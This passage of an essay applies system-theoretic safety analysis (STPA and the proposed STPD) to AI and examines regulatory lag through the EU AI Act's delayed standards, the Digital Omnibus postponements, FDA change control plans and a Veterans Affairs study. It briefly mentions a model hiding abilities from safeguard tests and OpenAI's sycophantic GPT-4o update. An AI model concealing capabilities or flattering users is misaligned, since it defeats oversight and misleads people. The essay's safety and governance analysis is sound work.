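In *STPD*, Harel (2026) objects that STPA assumes engineers can identify most hazards during design. He argues that this assumption fails when AI components change their behaviour during use and the number of possible states grows exponentially. One of his examples is a 2001 friendly-fire accident near Kandahar, Afghanistan. Someone replaced the battery in a GPS device, which reset it and changed the stored target from a Taliban position to the device's own location. The device had not broken, but its state no longer matched the mission.

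Harel's proposed extension, system-theoretic process design (STPD), would have a system continuously check its assumptions as it runs. All parts would share an explicit description of the current situation, and the system would switch to a restricted safe mode whenever the parts disagreed about it or the situation was unclear. The system would also enter this mode during every transition, until each part had confirmed the change. For an AI company, this might mean giving a new model few permissions until the people responsible for monitoring, code review and access had each confirmed that their controls were ready.

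The objection is partly unfair to STPA. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) notes that analysts are supposed to repeat STPA's steps throughout a technology's life, and Leveson's leading indicators are meant to check assumptions during operation. Harel is right that a check every few months can miss a change that happens overnight. But his method requires engineers to define the permitted situations in advance, so it reduces the need for foresight without removing it. He also acknowledges that it still needs to be formalised and empirically validated.

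A more practical worry is that people may take a completed analysis as proof of safety. Kroll and colleagues, who favour using STAMP, warn that this risk grows as the analysis becomes more detailed. The analysis is valid only within the boundary the analysts drew. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows that good results can reassure people even when none of them measures the actual problem. Barrett and colleagues do not claim completeness, and write that they know of no hazard analysis method that can guarantee finding everything.

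Kroll and colleagues also discuss whether additional safeguards make a complex system more dangerous by adding complexity. They adopt Leveson's answer that more control can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and keep checking it against that model. A control added without such a model can gradually stop matching the real system. By this standard, a company that carries a safeguard over from an old AI model to a new one should check it again, even if it worked well before.

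Kroll and colleagues consider it an open question whether STAMP works as well for AI as for aircraft, partly because developers shape an AI's behaviour through training data rather than written procedures. Rismani and colleagues had some encouraging results when they applied STPA to a system that predicts sepsis in premature babies, an automated insulin pump and a set of image generators. They found that its main steps worked with some adaptations. These case studies tested whether analysts could use the method, not whether it makes AI systems safer.

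The hardest problem is that even the developer may not know what an upgrade has changed. Engineers on Ariane 5 and the 737 MAX could have checked known figures against each other, but an AI company may have no such figures for a new model's abilities. OpenAI knew every change it had made to GPT-4o's training and still did not foresee the behaviour that resulted. The first level of Carlucci and colleagues' constraint refers to the model's actual capabilities. A company can't fully verify that it meets this level, because it can only compare its safeguards with the capabilities it has measured.

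A company can partly address this problem by restricting each new model until it has repeated the safeguard tests it ran on the old one. It can do this without knowing what has changed, although it would delay the release. This would deal with many ordinary mismatches, but not with abilities that the tests fail to reveal, especially if the model hides them. Carlucci and colleagues note that FRAM assumes nobody is deliberately working against the controls. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their approach could work for AI that is far more capable than people. They add that if an analysis showed that no effective control structure was possible, that would be a reason not to build the system.

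## Rules that change more slowly than the AI systems they govern

A company can hold back a new AI system until its safeguards are ready, but a regulator usually learns about the system later and knows less about it. In Leveson's terms, the regulator is also a controller, near the top of the safety control structure. It acts through licences, standards, inspections and fines, and gets feedback from companies' documents, test results and incident reports. Its process model of the systems on the market can become outdated even if every company reports honestly, because it takes time to review a system and even longer to change a rule. This delay is called regulatory lag.

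Leveson would rather have company management take responsibility for safety, with government stepping in where companies can't or won't. But government may step in too late, because standards can take years to develop. A 2026 LessWrong essay about her book calls this the "regulatory lag dilemma" and describes it as especially harmful in a field that moves as fast as AI.

Regulators face other difficulties besides speed. The essay's author, who modelled such risks at the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggests that they often lack the capacity for analysis and foresight, and that lobbying can distort their understanding. AI systems might make this worse by influencing politics and the courts, or might help regulators see changes coming. These possibilities come from Leveson's model, not from findings about a particular regulator.

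### When a review describes an old version

Suppose a regulator needs 60 days to review an AI system and the company updates it every 20 days. The review starts on day 0 with version 1. The company releases version 2 on day 20, version 3 on day 40 and version 4 on day 60, so the finished review describes a version three updates old. If the regulator then starts on version 4, it will finish on day 120, when version 7 comes out. Until then, its latest completed review still covers version 1.

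The number of updates during a review is roughly the length of the review divided by the time between updates. A regulator that cut its review to 30 days would fall only one or two updates behind. If the company then began to update every 10 days, the regulator would again be three updates behind.

The review becomes misleading when an update breaks an assumption it relied on, so the number of updates doesn't show how dangerous the gap is. Three updates to the colours of a menu would leave the review's conclusions intact, but a single update that let the system make payments could overturn them.

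This is the argument for requiring a review whenever a company makes a significant change, as well as on fixed dates. If the company releases an update every 20 days, an annual review would examine about one version in 18 and might miss the one that mattered. A review triggered by a significant change comes when the regulator is most likely to need it. If the company must also wait for the result before release, the regulator's process model stays current on the points that matter most.

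However, the wait gives companies a reason to describe their changes as minor. The trigger also fails if the right people never hear of the change, as happened with the FAA's certification engineers and the 737 MAX. Small changes can add up to a large one without any of them triggering a review, and people can start using an unchanged system in a new way. Scheduled reviews can catch both problems, so a regulator probably needs both scheduled reviews and reviews triggered by changes.

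### The EU AI Act

Parts of the European Union's AI Act have moved at very different speeds. The Act bans some uses of AI and sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For the high-risk rules to work as planned, companies need technical standards that turn the legal requirements into specific procedures, and each country needs authorities to enforce the rules. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and most of the high-risk rules were due to apply two years later.

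The standards were late. The European Commission, the EU's executive, requested them from two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023, more than a year before the law was final. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the organisations missed the first deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The aim was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

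Once a standard is published, the European Commission checks it against the law and, if it fits, lists it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the corresponding legal requirements, which is known as a "presumption of conformity". The first standard to reach this stage covers quality management. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable on 14 October. The others were still in development that month. On 27 November the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in this work, according to the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

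Many governments were late too. They had until 2 August 2025 to name one authority to supervise AI products and another to oversee the bodies that test them. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that Germany was among those that missed the deadline. By 17 June 2026, 9 of the 27 member states had named both authorities, 12 had made partial progress and 6 had named neither, according to the Future of Life Institute. Denmark's law took effect on the day of the deadline, so meeting it was possible. The European Commission had warned that it could start legal proceedings against countries that failed to appoint a supervisor.

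The Commission also had to issue guidance by 2 February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk, but it missed that deadline, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*.

For general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, lawmakers updated the law as the technology changed, but standards have lagged behind the law. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on these models, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added one before the law was final. The chapter has applied since August 2025, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for these models. It refers companies instead to a code of practice, which can help them comply but doesn't give them the presumption of conformity.

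### Which deadlines moved, and why

The EU responded by changing the dates. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied. It gives two main reasons for postponing them: standards and guidance were late, and so were the national authorities. Going ahead anyway, it argues, would have raised companies' costs too much. These were the main changes, with the dates in force in December 2026:

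| Obligation | Original date | Current date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National "sandboxes", where companies can test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

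The same law also amended the AI Act to prohibit, since 2 December 2026, AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban is subject to conditions that protect providers that have adequate safeguards. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban to a scandal involving the chatbot Grok. The Commission had proposed the Omnibus only in November 2025, so EU law can change within about a year when governments and the Parliament agree that it should.

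### Was the delay justified?

The case for delay is strong but limited. Without it, companies would have had to meet the high-risk requirements in August 2026 with no listed standards and, in some countries, no authority to answer their questions or check their work. They might have spent heavily on procedures that the standards later contradicted, and authorities in different countries might have interpreted the same requirement differently. The requirements would have been a weak safety constraint if nobody knew how to follow or enforce them. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* lists the wish to have standards and guidelines ready first as one reason for the delay. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from 29 June 2026, adds that legal certainty will help companies innovate.

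One argument against the delay is that the EU postponed the safeguards but left high-risk AI systems on the market. An AI company, by contrast, can restrict a model that has outgrown its safeguards. Other laws still apply to the high-risk systems, including rules on data protection and product safety, but the AI Act's own requirements will not cover the stand-alone systems for 16 more months.

The delay also exempts more systems. Under the amended law, a high-risk system already on the market when the requirements start to apply must meet them only if its design later changes significantly. Moving the start from August 2026 to December 2027 gives companies 16 more months to launch stand-alone systems under this exemption. They can keep selling new copies of the same model afterwards, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030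 even if their design hasn't changed.

This exemption works like a review triggered by significant change. It suits a system that the company updates often, because a major redesign would bring the system under the full requirements. But a company might put off a useful safety improvement to keep its exemption. The trigger also depends on the design, so it would miss a change in use like the one in Leveson's pacemaker example. A hiring tool could stay exempt for years while the jobs and applicants it assesses change.

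It might have been better to delay some requirements less than others. The requirement for a quality management system has had a listed standard since October 2026, but it will not apply to stand-alone systems until December 2027, the same date as requirements whose standards are unfinished. Companies need time to put a standard into practice, so applying the requirement in October 2026 would have been unreasonable, but a date earlier in 2027 might have been feasible.

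The Commission first proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support. The Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. With a fixed date, companies know when to be ready, and late standards cannot postpone the rules indefinitely. But the date can arrive before the standards are ready, as nearly happened in 2026. Under the amended law, the Commission is supposed to have the supporting measures in place in time, but the original date was also set on the assumption that they would be.

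Asynchronous evolution fits this case because the law moved ahead while the standards and authorities it relied on did not. The lawmakers who set the 2026 date evidently expected both to be ready. Unlike in the Black Hawk and 737 MAX accidents, the mismatch was public. The first missed deadline for standards came 16 months before the high-risk rules were due, and anyone could count the countries without authorities. A response agreed in advance, such as a decision about which requirements would go ahead without standards, would have helped more than additional feedback. There is a less visible gap in what regulators know about the AI systems themselves, because a country without a supervisor has nobody to gather that information under the Act.

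### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has another way to handle frequent updates to medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes certain future changes when it first applies, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another application if it follows the plan. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022.

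The FDA's guidance of December 2024 sets out three parts. For software that looks for possible tumours in lung scans, they could work like this:

- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining the software on images from a new type of scanner.
- **Modification protocol.** It explains how it will collect the data, retrain the software, test the result and release the update. It also sets the standard the new version must meet, for example that it misses no more tumours than the old one on scans that neither version has seen before.
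- **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

One early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff without specialist training to take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and later highlighted the manufacturer's use of a plan for future modifications.

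In the invented example with the 60-day review, such a plan would remove the wait for every update it covers. The regulator would no longer need to know each version in detail, because it would have approved limits on how the versions may differ. This is close to Leveson's idea of a signpost. The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn during use. Changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't require a new assessment.

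The approach depends on foresight, because a plan cannot cover a change that nobody thought of. The FDA wants the changes in a plan to be few, specific and testable, and to keep the device within its intended use. A manufacturer could not use the lung-scan plan to make the device diagnose heart disease, or to release an update that failed its tests. A plan also cannot guarantee that hospitals will go on using the device for the same kinds of patients.

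General-purpose models fit this approach poorly, because they have many uses and an update can change their behaviour in ways the developer did not expect. The sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, might well have satisfied a plan that relied on OpenAI's usual launch tests. A plan could still be useful for a narrower product built on such a model, where the manufacturer can state the product's purpose and test whether the product still serves it.

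### Rules without an owner

Even a good approval process doesn't ensure that anyone keeps the software up to date once hospitals use it. John Thomas, Eugenia Kim and colleagues at MIT studied this problem at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large public health system. In *System Safety for Health Information Technology* (2025), they applied STPA to the department's health software, including clinical decision support, which gives doctors and nurses alerts and recommendations about patients.

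They found seven factors behind recurring weaknesses. Two of them closely match the causes of asynchronous evolution:

- **Unused or delayed feedback.** If reports of a bad alert arrive late or nobody acts on them, the people in charge go on believing that it works.
- **Clinical rules without an owner.** Medical knowledge changes, so someone has to revise the rules that produce the alerts. If that is nobody's job, an outdated rule can stay in use even though many doctors know it is wrong.

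The other five were reactive monitoring, limited resources, inadequate oversight, competing priorities and a failure to learn enough from past events. Thomas and colleagues concluded that many failures came from how people governed and maintained the technology, not just from the technology itself. They recommended new oversight roles, more proactive monitoring and better coordination with software vendors. An earlier MIT study of US laboratory data, based on interviews with fifty people from government, laboratories and industry, found a similar problem at a higher level of the system, where data standards were often ambiguous or outdated and responsibility was split between agencies.

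The Veterans Affairs study is only indirect evidence about AI. Some clinical decision support uses machine learning, but the study's finding about ownership concerns rules that people wrote by hand, such as a warning when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact. A doctor can read such a rule and compare it with current medical advice, which makes it easier to check than a trained model. A hospital that has nobody to keep its written rules current would probably find it even harder to notice when an AI model no longer suits its patients.
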